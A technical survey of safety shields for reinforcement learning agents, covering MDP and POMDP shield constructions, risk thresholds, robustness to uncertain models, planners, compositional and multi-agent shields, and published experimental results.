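A winning region usually allows many policies, so an agent can learn its own. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent must balance trying new actions with using the best ones it knows. Trying a new action can cause a collision, so a runtime shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The designer verifies the shield instead of the policy, so the guarantee holds whatever the agent learns. The basic construction assumes an MDP, where the shield can observe the true state.

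### The classical shield

The classical shield tolerates no risk. A program first computes the safe states, from which some policy avoids the bad states with certainty:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state where each available action has some chance of leading out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states disappear.

In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly those actions that can lead only to remaining states. If the agent in the two-door problem could see which door is safe, the shield would let it listen or open the safe door and would block it from opening the other door.

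The model needs only the features that matter for safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues built shields for Pac-Man, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. The dots affect the score but not the danger. Leaving them out reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proves two properties of the classical shield, correctness and minimal interference. The shield is correct because every allowed action leads to a safe state and every safe state has at least one allowed action. An agent that starts in a safe state therefore stays in safe states and always has an allowed action.

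The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. It blocks an action only if that action has some chance of leading to a removed state. From there, every action has some chance of leading to a state that the program removed earlier, and so on back to a bad state. A policy with zero risk of reaching a bad state therefore never proposes a blocked action.

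### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a blocked action with an allowed one. The designer decides on the replacement, which might be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the allowed action that the agent rates highest.

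In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out that a pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can restrict its choice to a given list of actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can bias learning because the reward may result from an action the agent did not choose.

Either kind of shield is easy to turn into the other. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged are the ones a pre-shield should allow, and a designer can turn a pre-shield into a post-shield by adding a rule for replacing unsafe actions. If the agent picks its actions at random, the rule can drop the unsafe actions and scale up the probabilities of the others until they add up to 1.

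### Tolerating some risk

In many models every policy has some risk, so the classical shield has no safe state to start from. In others, it blocks nearly everything because almost every action has a tiny chance of leading to disaster. Jansen and colleagues therefore proposed the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one. Let r(s, a) be the lowest probability of ever entering a bad state after taking action a in state s, assuming that all later choices are as safe as possible. Let r(s) be the smallest of these numbers over all actions in s. The δ-shield allows action a if

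δ · r(s, a) ≤ r(s).

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0. When δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. It always allows at least one action, so the agent never gets stuck. But if the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action for any positive δ.

By 2020, Jansen and colleagues had tested the shield on Pac-Man, looking ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues also warned that a sequence of bad choices can still violate the requirement with high probability, because r(s, a) is calculated on the assumption that all later behaviour is safe.

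*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this happens. An agent makes two decisions in a row, each between a careful action and a risky one. The careful action has no immediate danger, while the risky one leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. A last step after both decisions has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent is careful twice, 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 if it takes the risky action once, and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271 if it takes it twice. The total risk must be at most 0.2, so one risky action is acceptable and two are not.

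No value of δ enforces this. At both decisions, the risky action has r(s, a) = 0.19 and the careful one has 0.1. If δ is at most 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526, the shield allows both risky actions and the total risk can reach 0.271. If δ is larger, the shield blocks both, although taking only one would be acceptable. A correct shield has to track whether the agent has already taken a risky action.

### No shield is both safe and maximally permissive

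Even a shield that tracks the full history cannot provide both of the classical shield's guarantees. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model in which a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. The agent may therefore plan to take the fatal action in one of the rooms, but not in both.

Suppose that a shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and that the agent arrives in the left room and proposes the fatal action.

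- If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with an agent that would have acted safely in the right room. That agent's total risk is exactly 0.5, so its policy is safe and the shield is not maximally permissive.
- If the shield allows it, the shield must block the fatal action in the right room, because otherwise an agent could take it in both rooms and die with certainty. But then the shield interferes with an agent that takes the fatal action only in the right room, whose policy is also safe.

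Both cases contradict the assumption. Adding one random step before the coin toss extends the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1.

A policy's total risk depends on what it would do on every possible path, but a shield has information only about the path the agent took. This does not matter when the risk limit is zero, because a policy has zero total risk only if it has zero risk on every path.

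### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield for limited risk therefore has to assume how the agent would have acted on the other paths. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible. It keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added. Each choice adds the amount by which it raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of the path up to that point. The shield blocks a choice if the total would exceed the limit minus the lowest risk achievable at the start.

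In the example with two decisions, the agent may add at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of risk. The first risky action adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. A second one would add 0.9 · 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, which is above the limit, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other paths. It adds up how much the agent's choices have lowered the highest possible risk, and allows risky actions only once these reductions bring that risk below the limit. In the same example, the highest possible risk is 0.271, so the agent must first lower it by 0.071. A careful first action lowers it to 0.19, a reduction of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, so the shield then allows the risky action at the second decision.

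| Decisions where the agent takes the risky action | Total risk | δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | δ-shield, δ = 0.6 | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | allows | allows | allows | allows |
| First only | 0.19 | allows | blocks | allows | blocks |
| Second only | 0.19 | allows | blocks | allows | allows |
| Both | 0.271 | allows | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The optimistic shield makes no mistakes here, because the only way to leave the single path is to enter a bad state. In the model with two rooms, it allows the fatal action in either room, since each adds 0.5 to the risk, so the total can reach 1. The pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both rooms. Of the two, only the pessimistic shield guarantees safety in general, but it can block safe policies, while the optimistic shield never interferes with them.

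Saturated shields lie between these two. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. In the model with two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in the left room and another only in the right. Others divide the risk, for instance by allowing the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 in the left room and up to 0.7 in the right. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but their proof gives no general method for computing one.

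The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice to the shield only if the shield would stay safe when allowing that choice after the same history. The order matters because allowing a risky but useless choice early can use up the allowed risk that a useful choice would need later.

The same construction works while the agent is running, as long as the shield changes only between runs. If it changed after every step, the agent in the two-room model could propose the fatal action for whichever room it entered. The shield would allow that action each time because the other room's action would not yet be in the list, and the agent would always die.

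### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a power-management task, where a device should serve many requests before its battery runs out, and on navigation tasks. The lowest achievable risk was 0 in all of these models, so the original δ-shield blocked every risky choice. They also tested an additive δ-shield, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the minimum. Each cell in the last three columns gives the agent's risk with the shield and the share of its actions that the shield allowed.

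| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, reward-seeking | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Small drone model, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Large drone model, reward-seeking | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% |
| Small drone model, random | 0.2 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% |

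The additive δ-shield broke the limit in the first two rows, where it had no effect. In the other two rows, it happened to be safe and allowed more than the log-based shield. A user could not have known this beforehand without also checking the agent's policy. The log-based shield always stayed within the limit, but for the random agent it was no better than the classical shield, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history.

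The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical shield, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield. Building a shield during operation worked almost as well as using a log of a million steps. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these shields rely on correct transition probabilities, which a designer often has to estimate from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true one with high confidence. Its shield assumes the least favourable probabilities within these intervals.

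They also avoid the choice between safety and permissiveness by requiring the agent to declare, along with each action, a violation budget for every possible next state. This budget is the risk the agent may still take from that state. The shield accepts the declaration if the average of these budgets, under the least favourable probabilities, is no higher than the current budget, and if no state's budget is below the lowest risk achievable from it.

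In the model with two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To take the fatal action in the left room, it must assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right before the coin toss. Every safe policy matches some division of the budget, and no division permits the fatal action in both rooms, so the shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent now supplies the missing information about the path it does not take.

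In the experiments, shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often broke the limit when there were few samples. The interval-based shields stayed within it, although with very few samples the intervals were too wide to build a shield. Each measurement used only 15 test runs for each of three trained agents, so the proof is the main evidence for these shields.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shielding method that starts without any data and assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method estimates the probabilities while the agent learns, and by default it recomputes the shield every 1,000 runs. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the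 action, whereas an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

A robust shield can prevent the agent from gathering data that would show an action is harmless. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in the 5% of steps where it explores at random, which gives up any strict guarantee during training. In one of their models, the final policy ended badly in 40.1% of runs for an unshielded agent and in 0.0% for the agent with the adaptive shield.

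That result depended on how far ahead the shield looked. The agent in this model chooses between two 100-step roads, one of which is dangerous. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than having no shield, while one that looked 100 steps ahead removed the risk. Robust shields were not always safer. In an aircraft model, the robust shield kept the agent on the first tolerable route it had found, because the shield overestimated the risk of less familiar routes.

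### Attaching a shield to a learning agent

Until recently, researchers who wanted to use a shield had to write their own code to connect the model checker to the learning software. Pranger and Könighofer's library TempestPy, which builds on Storm, provides this connection for programs that use Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model in PRISM's language, a safety property and a risk threshold. The library computes r(s, a) for every state and action once, before training, then wraps the learning environment in a pre-shield or a post-shield. If no action stays within the threshold, the shield falls back on the least risky one.

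In a test with slippery tiles next to lava, unshielded agents learned to reach the goal reasonably often but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Shielded agents rarely fell in. The library stores every state individually, so it works only for small models.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold. This is true for a threshold of 0, which gives the classical shield. For higher thresholds, their definition limits the risk of each action but not the total risk. In the example with two decisions and a threshold of 0.2, each risky action has a risk of 0.19, so the shield allows both and the total risk reaches 0.271.

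The user must also supply a translation function that maps each observation to one state of the model. This is easy if the observation contains the agent's coordinates. If several states produce the same observation, no such function can always return the correct state.

### The corridor

A small example shows what goes wrong when a shield runs on a guess of the state:

- An agent stands outside a corridor and can enter it or walk past. Walking past is safe.
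- Inside, the agent must turn left or right and cannot go back. One turn leads to the exit and the other is fatal.
- Which turn is safe depends on a hidden state that never changes. Each is equally likely, and nothing the agent observes depends on it.

The MDP shield handles each hidden state separately. Whether the safe turn is left or right, an agent that knew the state could enter the corridor and take that turn without risk, so the shield allows entry in both cases. But the agent can't see the state, so once inside it has to pick a turn at random, and it dies with probability 1/2.

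A shield can still fail with a better guess of the hidden state. Suppose the agent's information implies that the left turn is safe with probability 0.85. A shield that acts on the most likely state allows entry and then only the left turn. It calculates the risk as 0, but the actual risk is 0.15. A post-shield can even cause the accident. If the right turn is the safe one and the agent chooses it, the shield replaces it with the fatal left turn.

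A more cautious shield could allow only actions that the MDP shield allows in every possible state. This works in the two-door problem, where it blocks both doors and leaves the agent free to listen. It fails in the corridor, because the MDP shield allows entering in both states. At the turn, the cautious shield blocks both actions, and the agent can no longer walk past.

Using the exact belief to average the risks from the MDP does not help either. If each turn is safe with probability 1/2, the average risk of entering is still 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0 = 0. In the underlying MDP, the agent sees the state before it has to turn, so the average is only a lower bound on the true risk, and a shield needs an upper bound. The shields for limited risk have the same weakness. Entering does not change the lowest achievable risk in either state, so the optimistic shield records no added risk, whatever the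 limit or δ.

Blocking entry whenever the agent is uncertain would be too strict, because the agent may learn which turn is safe after it enters. If a sign in the corridor always identifies the safe turn, entry carries no risk. The lowest risk of entering is 0.15 if the sign is right 85% of the time, and 0.5 if there is no sign. The MDP shield calculates a risk of 0 in all three cases.

### What a shield for hidden states needs

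An extension to POMDPs has to supply three things that the MDP shield either gets from the visible state or does not need:

1. **A summary of the history.** For zero risk the belief support is enough, whereas a limit on the probability of harm requires the belief itself. If the shield replaces an action, it must update the summary with the action that the agent actually carried out.
2. **A check that accounts for future ignorance.** Before it allows an action, the shield must confirm that a safe way to continue exists after every observation that could follow. This continuation may depend only on what the agent will know by then. In the corridor without a sign, the check fails for entering, because no single turn is safe in both states.
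3. **A safe fallback action.** The shield needs an action that is safe in every state the agent considers possible, in case it has to block what the agent proposes. Outside the corridor, this action is to walk past. At the turn there is none, so the shield has to intervene one step earlier, while a fallback still exists.

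## Building a shield that allows no risk when the state is hidden

A belief-support shield meets all three needs. It tracks the set of states the agent may be in, called the belief support, and uses a winning region to check that a safe continuation exists after every observation. Every support in the region has at least one allowed action, so the agent never gets stuck. Junges and colleagues proposed this shield together with their method for computing winning regions.

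### How the shield works

A program computes the winning region before the agent starts. The shield then repeats four steps:

1. Keep the current belief support B, which is initially the set of possible starting states.
2. For every available action a and every observation z that could follow, compute the next support.
3. Allow a only if all of these supports are in the winning region.
4. After the agent has acted, update B with the action it carried out and the observation it received.

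The program stores only the largest winning supports, so the third step only has to check whether the next support is a subset of a stored one.

In the corridor, this shield allows entry if a sign always identifies the safe turn, because each reading leaves only one hidden state in the support. Without a sign, or with one that is right only 85% of the time, both hidden states remain in the support, so the shield blocks entry.

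### Avoiding bad states and reaching the goal

A shielded agent that starts in the winning region enters a bad state with probability 0, whichever allowed actions it chooses. This holds even if the agent is untrained or badly programmed, because the true state is always in the support, allowed actions lead only to supports in the winning region, and none of these supports contains a bad state.

Guaranteeing that the agent reaches the goal requires a further assumption, because the shield can block actions but cannot make the agent take a particular one. In the version of the two-door problem with revealing signals, an agent could keep listening after it has learned which door is safe. Junges and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any support that occurs infinitely often. They state as a theorem that every fair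 agent behind the shield reaches the goal almost surely.

The theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose that two states look alike and the agent starts in either with equal probability. The action "swap" always takes it to the other state. The action "try" takes it from the second state to the first, but from the first state it leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to the second state. An agent that alternates between the two actions, starting with "swap", takes both infinitely often. But if it starts in the first state, it is in the second whenever it tries, so it never reaches the goal.

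It is enough for the agent to give every allowed action at least some fixed positive probability at every step, provided that the region contains a path to the goal from every state in each support, as in the state-by-state check. Many learning agents meet this condition while they explore, but an agent that gradually stops exploring does not, nor does a trained agent that always takes the action it rates highest.

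Even a fair agent may take arbitrarily long. A designer who needs a deadline can add a step counter to the model and treat running out of time as a bad state.

### Which parts of the model have to be right

Computing the region and updating the support both depend only on which transitions are possible, so the shield needs the model's graph but not its probabilities.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives two theorems about how accurate the graph must be. For a reach-avoid specification, the graph must contain exactly the transitions that are really possible. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the graph may contain extra transitions as long as no real one is missing. Extra transitions can make the tracked support too large, but it still contains the true state, so the shield stays safe but may be too cautious.

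However, an extra transition can keep the agent from its goal. Suppose the model of the two-door problem includes revealing signals that the real sensor never produces. The shield then lets the agent listen until such a signal arrives, so the agent stays safe but waits forever without opening a door.

Carr and colleagues suggest that a shield may still improve safety or performance when the graph meets neither condition. All their experiments used a correct graph, so they did not test this.

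### Reinforcement learning behind a shield

Carr and colleagues experimented with the six board tasks of Junges and colleagues and five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, REINFORCE and a version of SAC with memory. The tasks are hard to learn because the agent receives little or no reward until it reaches its goal. Computing a shield took between two seconds and three minutes.

Besides the shield, they tested a state estimator, which gives the agent the belief support as an additional input but does not block any actions. They also removed the shield from some agents after 1,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. The table shows the violations by REINFORCE agents, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

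| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent whose shield is gradually removed keeps most of the benefit but has no guarantee. This may be acceptable if the bad states are a nuisance rather than a danger.

Giving an agent extra information did not replace the shield. In the Obstacle task, a robot that does not know its position must avoid traps. A shielded agent that received only the observation did far better there than an unshielded agent that also received the belief support and the list of actions that a shield would have allowed.

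The ratings that a DQN agent gave its actions suggest why. At one point in Obstacle, the agent could have been in either of two columns, and moving south was useful in one but risky in the other. The agent rated south at 784, higher than any other direction, and kept going south until it hit a trap, which carried a penalty of 1,000. When only the risky column was possible, it rated south at −456. It had apparently learned about the danger but still chose south when the column was uncertain because that move rated best on average. A shield prevents the agent from taking such a risk for a better average result.

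The shield also speeds up learning, because the agent survives long enough to find the reward. In Obstacle, an unshielded agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. A shielded REINFORCE agent needed about 2,000 episodes to learn the task from observations alone, and far fewer when the state estimator also gave it the belief support.

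The shield helped little in Evade, where a robot must reach an exit without being caught. It raised a random agent's chance of success from about 1% to 8% and hardly changed the reward of trained agents. It often blocked nothing, and many of the actions it did block had only a tiny risk of collision.

A shield can lower the reward. In Refuel, where a rover has to manage its energy, an unshielded agent did better than a shielded one when episodes were very short. The unshielded agent risked running out of energy and often reached the target in under 13 steps, while the shielded agent turned back to recharge and ran out of time. The difference disappeared in longer episodes.

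### Shielding a planner

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, the planner that simulates many possible futures before each step. POMCP approximates a belief with a collection of sampled states, called particles.

There are two ways to attach the shield. Prior pruning checks only the agent's next action. It simulates each action from the current particles and removes the action if a resulting support lies outside the winning region. On-the-fly backtracking makes this check at every simulated step, so the planner also discards unsafe actions that come later in its plans.

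In the paper's example, each move takes a robot one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. The robot knows only that it is on the second or third square of a row with an obstacle on the fifth. If it is on the third, moving east could take it into the obstacle, so the shield removes that action.

Sheng and colleagues also compute the winning region in two ways, which gives four methods in total. The centralised version analyses the whole model. The factored version divides it into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and works backwards from the goal:

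1. Model each room separately, and include the squares outside it that the robot can reach in one move.
2. Compute the winning region of the room that contains the goal.
3. In each neighbouring room, treat exits into a known winning region as goals and compute that room's region.
4. Whenever a room gains new goals, recompute its region and check its neighbours again. Stop when nothing changes.

In the 2023 experiments, all four methods avoided unsafe states in every run, while POMCP without a shield entered some in every model. Each cell in the table gives the average reward over ten runs and the planning time per step. Reaching the target earns 1,000.

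| Task | States | No shield | Centralised, pruning | Centralised, on the fly | Factored, pruning | Factored, on the fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 9 × 9 | 82 | 974; 0.13 s | 944; 0.18 s | 962; 0.32 s | 939; 0.18 s | 964; 0.28 s |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 | 470 | 742; 1.19 s | −262; 1.36 s | 905; 0.81 s | −260; 1.41 s | 761; 0.81 s |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 | 1,081 | −199; 1.54 s | no region | no region | −248; 1.15 s | 934; 0.62 s |
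| Rocks, 6 × 6 | 4,157 | 1,001; 0.16 s | 493; 0.33 s | 1,021; 0.36 s | 841; 0.32 s | 1,062; 0.32 s |
| Rocks, 9 × 9 | 1.2 million | 1,008; 0.87 s | no region | no region | −119; 1.33 s | 540; 1.40 s |

Sheng and colleagues call the additional planning time negligible. In the worst case, planning with a shield took about two and a half times as long as planning without one, but only a third of a second per step. In Refuel, shielding often made planning faster because the planner had fewer branches to explore. Computing the winning region usually took a few seconds, but the centralised version did not finish within an hour on three of the nine models.

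On-the-fly backtracking usually achieved higher reward than pruning. Pruning checks only the next action, so the planner bases its estimates on later actions that the shield will block. With pruning, the robot in the 9 × 9 Refuel task stayed safe, but its negative reward implies that it seldom or never reached the target. POMCP picks the action with the highest estimate, so the fairness theorem does not apply to it.

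The safety guarantee can fail because a sample of particles can miss a possible state. The experiments used 10,000 particles for the initial belief. A sample that size would miss a state with probability one in a million about 99% of the time, and the shield would then ignore that state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for pruning, but it also affects on-the-fly backtracking. Tracking the support exactly, as the reinforcement-learning shield does, would remove the problem, and it requires only the graph, which the designer already needs to compute the winning region.

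Factoring can also lose winning states. In another of the paper's examples, a robot stands just inside a room, where moving forward or sideways risks hitting an obstacle. It can safely step back into the previous room and try again until it happens to move two squares, past the dangerous spot. This plan works with probability 1, but it requires the robot to go back and forth between the rooms. Each room's squares are winning only if the other's are, so an algorithm that works backwards from known winning squares never finds the plan.

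### Combining smaller shields

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, build a separate shield for each part of the model and run all the shields together. Each part consists of its own states plus those the agent can reach from them in one step. The added states serve as end points because another part covers what happens there. Each shield tracks which states in its part the agent could be in, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it.

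If the parts together cover the whole model and its initial states, no allowed run enters a bad state. This can be proved one step at a time, because every state that an action could lead to belongs to some part, and that part's shield blocks the action if the state is bad.

This theorem does not guarantee that some action is always allowed. If the agent may be in either of two parts, and one local shield allows only moves north while the other allows only moves south, together they block every action. The corridor could cause a similar problem if the outside and the inside were separate parts. The outer shield would treat the entrance as a harmless end point and allow entry, and the inner shield would then block both turns.

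For reach-avoid specifications, the method gives each part a local goal that leads towards the overall goal, and computes the part's shield for every way the agent may enter it. This should expose traps such as the corridor, but the paper does not prove that it does.

The table compares computing times for a single shield and for a combination of local ones.

| Task | States | Single shield | Combined shields |
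|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | no result | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | no result | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | no result | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude, but in the state counts they report, the largest models solved with combined shields have only about 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest solved with a single shield.

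Agents with either kind of shield had no violations. During training, agents with combined shields reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for a single shield and 25% for no shield. After training, the rates were 95% with either kind of shield and 40% without one. The researchers divided the models by hand, mostly into quadrants of the board. They suggest that a program could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between them.

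### Several agents with separate views

With several agents, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment. Suppose two robots stand next to the same free square, which only one of them can safely enter. If they cannot communicate and the shield lets each robot choose whether to enter or wait, they may collide. The shield has to let only one robot enter and make the other wait, even if the first robot stays where it is.

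Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compile such shields from a designer's rules for which overall states may safely follow one another. A program turns these rules into a global shield that lists actions for each agent such that every combination of the listed actions is safe. It then derives a local shield for each agent. The local shield tracks every situation the global shield could be in, given what that agent has observed, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

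A shared plan can make up for missing observations. In one example, two robots that see nothing must pass each other to reach their targets. A shield based only on their current observations cannot help, since their observations never change. The compiled shield takes both robots through a fixed sequence of three safe steps. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the probability of a collision is 0.

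Yang and Yoshida also tested random movement on a 4 × 4 board with nine obstacles. Their cautious shield applies one rule in all situations, while their permissive shield has a separate rule for each combination of observations. A shield fails when it has no action to offer an agent that is sure to be safe.

| Robots | Shield | Viewing distance | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
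|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | – | 73% | – | 27% |
| 2 | cautious | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | permissive | 2 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 2 | permissive | 1 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| 2 | permissive | 0 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 3 | none | – | 97% | – | 3% |
| 3 | permissive | 2 | 0% | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | permissive | 1 | 0% | 41% | 26% |

The shields prevented all collisions, but the permissive shield often ran out of safe actions when the robots saw too little. A real system would need a way to stop safely in that case. The cautious shield never failed, mostly because it kept the robots where they were.

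### How to recognise a faulty shield

A missing transition is the most dangerous error. Suppose the designer of the two-door problem assumes a perfect sensor, but the real one is right 85% of the time. After one reading that indicates the left door is safe, the tracked support contains only the state in which that door is safe. The shield then allows the agent to open it, and the agent enters the bad state with probability 0.15.

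The agent can discover the error if it keeps listening. A later reading for the right door would be impossible under the model, so the updated support would be empty. A shield should treat an empty support as an alarm and stop relying on the model. But an agent that opens a door after the first reading discovers the error only through the accident, and in other models a wrong support may never become empty.

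Merged observations can make the shield too restrictive. If a sensor cannot distinguish two situations, they end up in the same support, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in both. As supports grow, fewer actions remain. The agent may then repeat one harmless action, as the robots under the cautious shield did, or the initial support may be losing, so that no shield exists. To test whether missing information is the cause, the designer can give the model a better sensor, compute the region again, and check whether the shield now allows the blocked actions.

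A shield may also block safe actions because the program found only part of the winning region. The agent stays safe but cannot enter areas that the program has not yet proved safe, and these may contain the best rewards. Junges and colleagues warn that this can harm an agent's final performance. Training alone will not reveal the problem, because the agent never observes the rewards in the blocked areas. The designer can let the computation run longer, or use the solver to search for a winning policy from a support that the shield keeps rejecting. If the solver finds one, the program can add the support to the region, but a failed search does not prove that the support is losing.

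In the two-door problem, even a correct shield with a complete region prevents the agent from doing anything useful. The initial support is losing for the reach-avoid specification, so a shield can only enforce avoidance, which it does by never letting the agent open a door. The rescue robot therefore cannot use this shield, even though its designer would accept a 1% risk of opening the wrong door.

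## Building a shield that allows limited risk with uncertain sensors

The rescue robot needs a shield that accounts for how likely each state is. The simplest one reuses a shield for the underlying MDP and computes the probability that the MDP shield would allow the action.

### A threshold on the belief

Let Ω(s) be the set of actions that the MDP shield allows in state s. For an action a and a belief b, let φₐ(b) be the total probability that b gives to states s where Ω(s) contains a. The belief-threshold shield allows a if φₐ(b) ≥ β, where β is a threshold that the designer chooses.

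In the two-door problem, φₐ(b) for opening a door is the belief that the door is safe. With β = 0.95, the shield blocks both doors at a lead of one, where the belief in the favoured door is 0.85. At a lead of two, the belief is 0.970, so the shield allows the agent to open that door. The rescue robot's designer accepts a 1% risk and sets β = 0.99, so the robot has to wait for a lead of three. In an early shield of this kind, from *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), human experts described which beliefs justify which actions, and the shield blocked any other action that the planner POMCP proposed.

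The threshold limits the risk of each decision but not the risk of the whole run. Suppose the robot must pass through ten pairs of doors and opens each at a lead of two. Every decision satisfies β = 0.95, but the probability that all ten succeed is only 0.9698¹⁰ ≈ 0.736. An overall probability of 0.95 requires each decision to succeed with probability 0.9949. A lead of three falls just short, so the robot needs a lead of four.

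### Estimating the sensor from data

The calculation also assumes that the designer knows how often the sensor errs. If the sensor is a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images, the designer has to estimate its error rates from labelled images. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield for this case. They assume the transition probabilities are known exactly and replace each Z(o | s), the chance of reading o in state s, with an interval. The result is an interval POMDP.

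Each interval is computed from a count by the Clopper–Pearson method. Suppose the data contain n images taken in state s, and the network labelled k of them o. The lower end of the interval for Z(o | s) is the value at which a count of k or more would have probability α/2, and the upper end is the value at which a count of k or less would have probability α/2. The interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, however small the sample. If a sensor in the two-door problem was right in 170 of 200 tests, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 0.793 to 0.896.

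The shield's guarantee requires all the intervals to be correct. A model with 16 states and 16 possible readings has 256 intervals. They are all correct with probability at least 0.95 if each one fails with probability at most 0.05/256, or about 0.0002. If each interval had only 95% confidence, this argument would guarantee nothing. The stricter requirement makes the intervals wider and the shield more cautious.

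If the designer estimates a separate error rate for every state, the data need not come from the controller that will use the shield. A new controller may visit other states more often, but this does not change how the sensor behaves in each state. Fog or a dirty lens does change the sensor's behavior, and the intervals do not account for this because they cover only sampling error. They become narrower as the designer collects more data, whether or not conditions later change.

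### Why the possible beliefs are hard to track

With intervals instead of exact error rates, a history no longer determines a single belief. Suppose the accuracy in the two-door problem lies between 0.793 and 0.896 for each door. After two readings for the left door, the belief that this door is safe lies between 0.936 and 0.987. The shield has to use the lowest possible belief, so with β = 0.95 it blocks the agent from opening the door. It would have allowed this if the designer had trusted the estimate of 0.85. After a third reading for the left door, the lowest possible belief is 0.983, and the shield allows the agent to open it.

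Opposite readings also no longer cancel out. After one reading for each door, the belief lies between 0.36 and 0.64 if each door has a fixed but unknown accuracy. Scarbro and Mangal let the error rates take any value in their intervals at every step, which widens the range to between 0.31 and 0.69. This choice is safe, and it lets the program update the set of beliefs step by step without storing the whole history. But the range is wider than necessary if the real sensor's error rates don't change.

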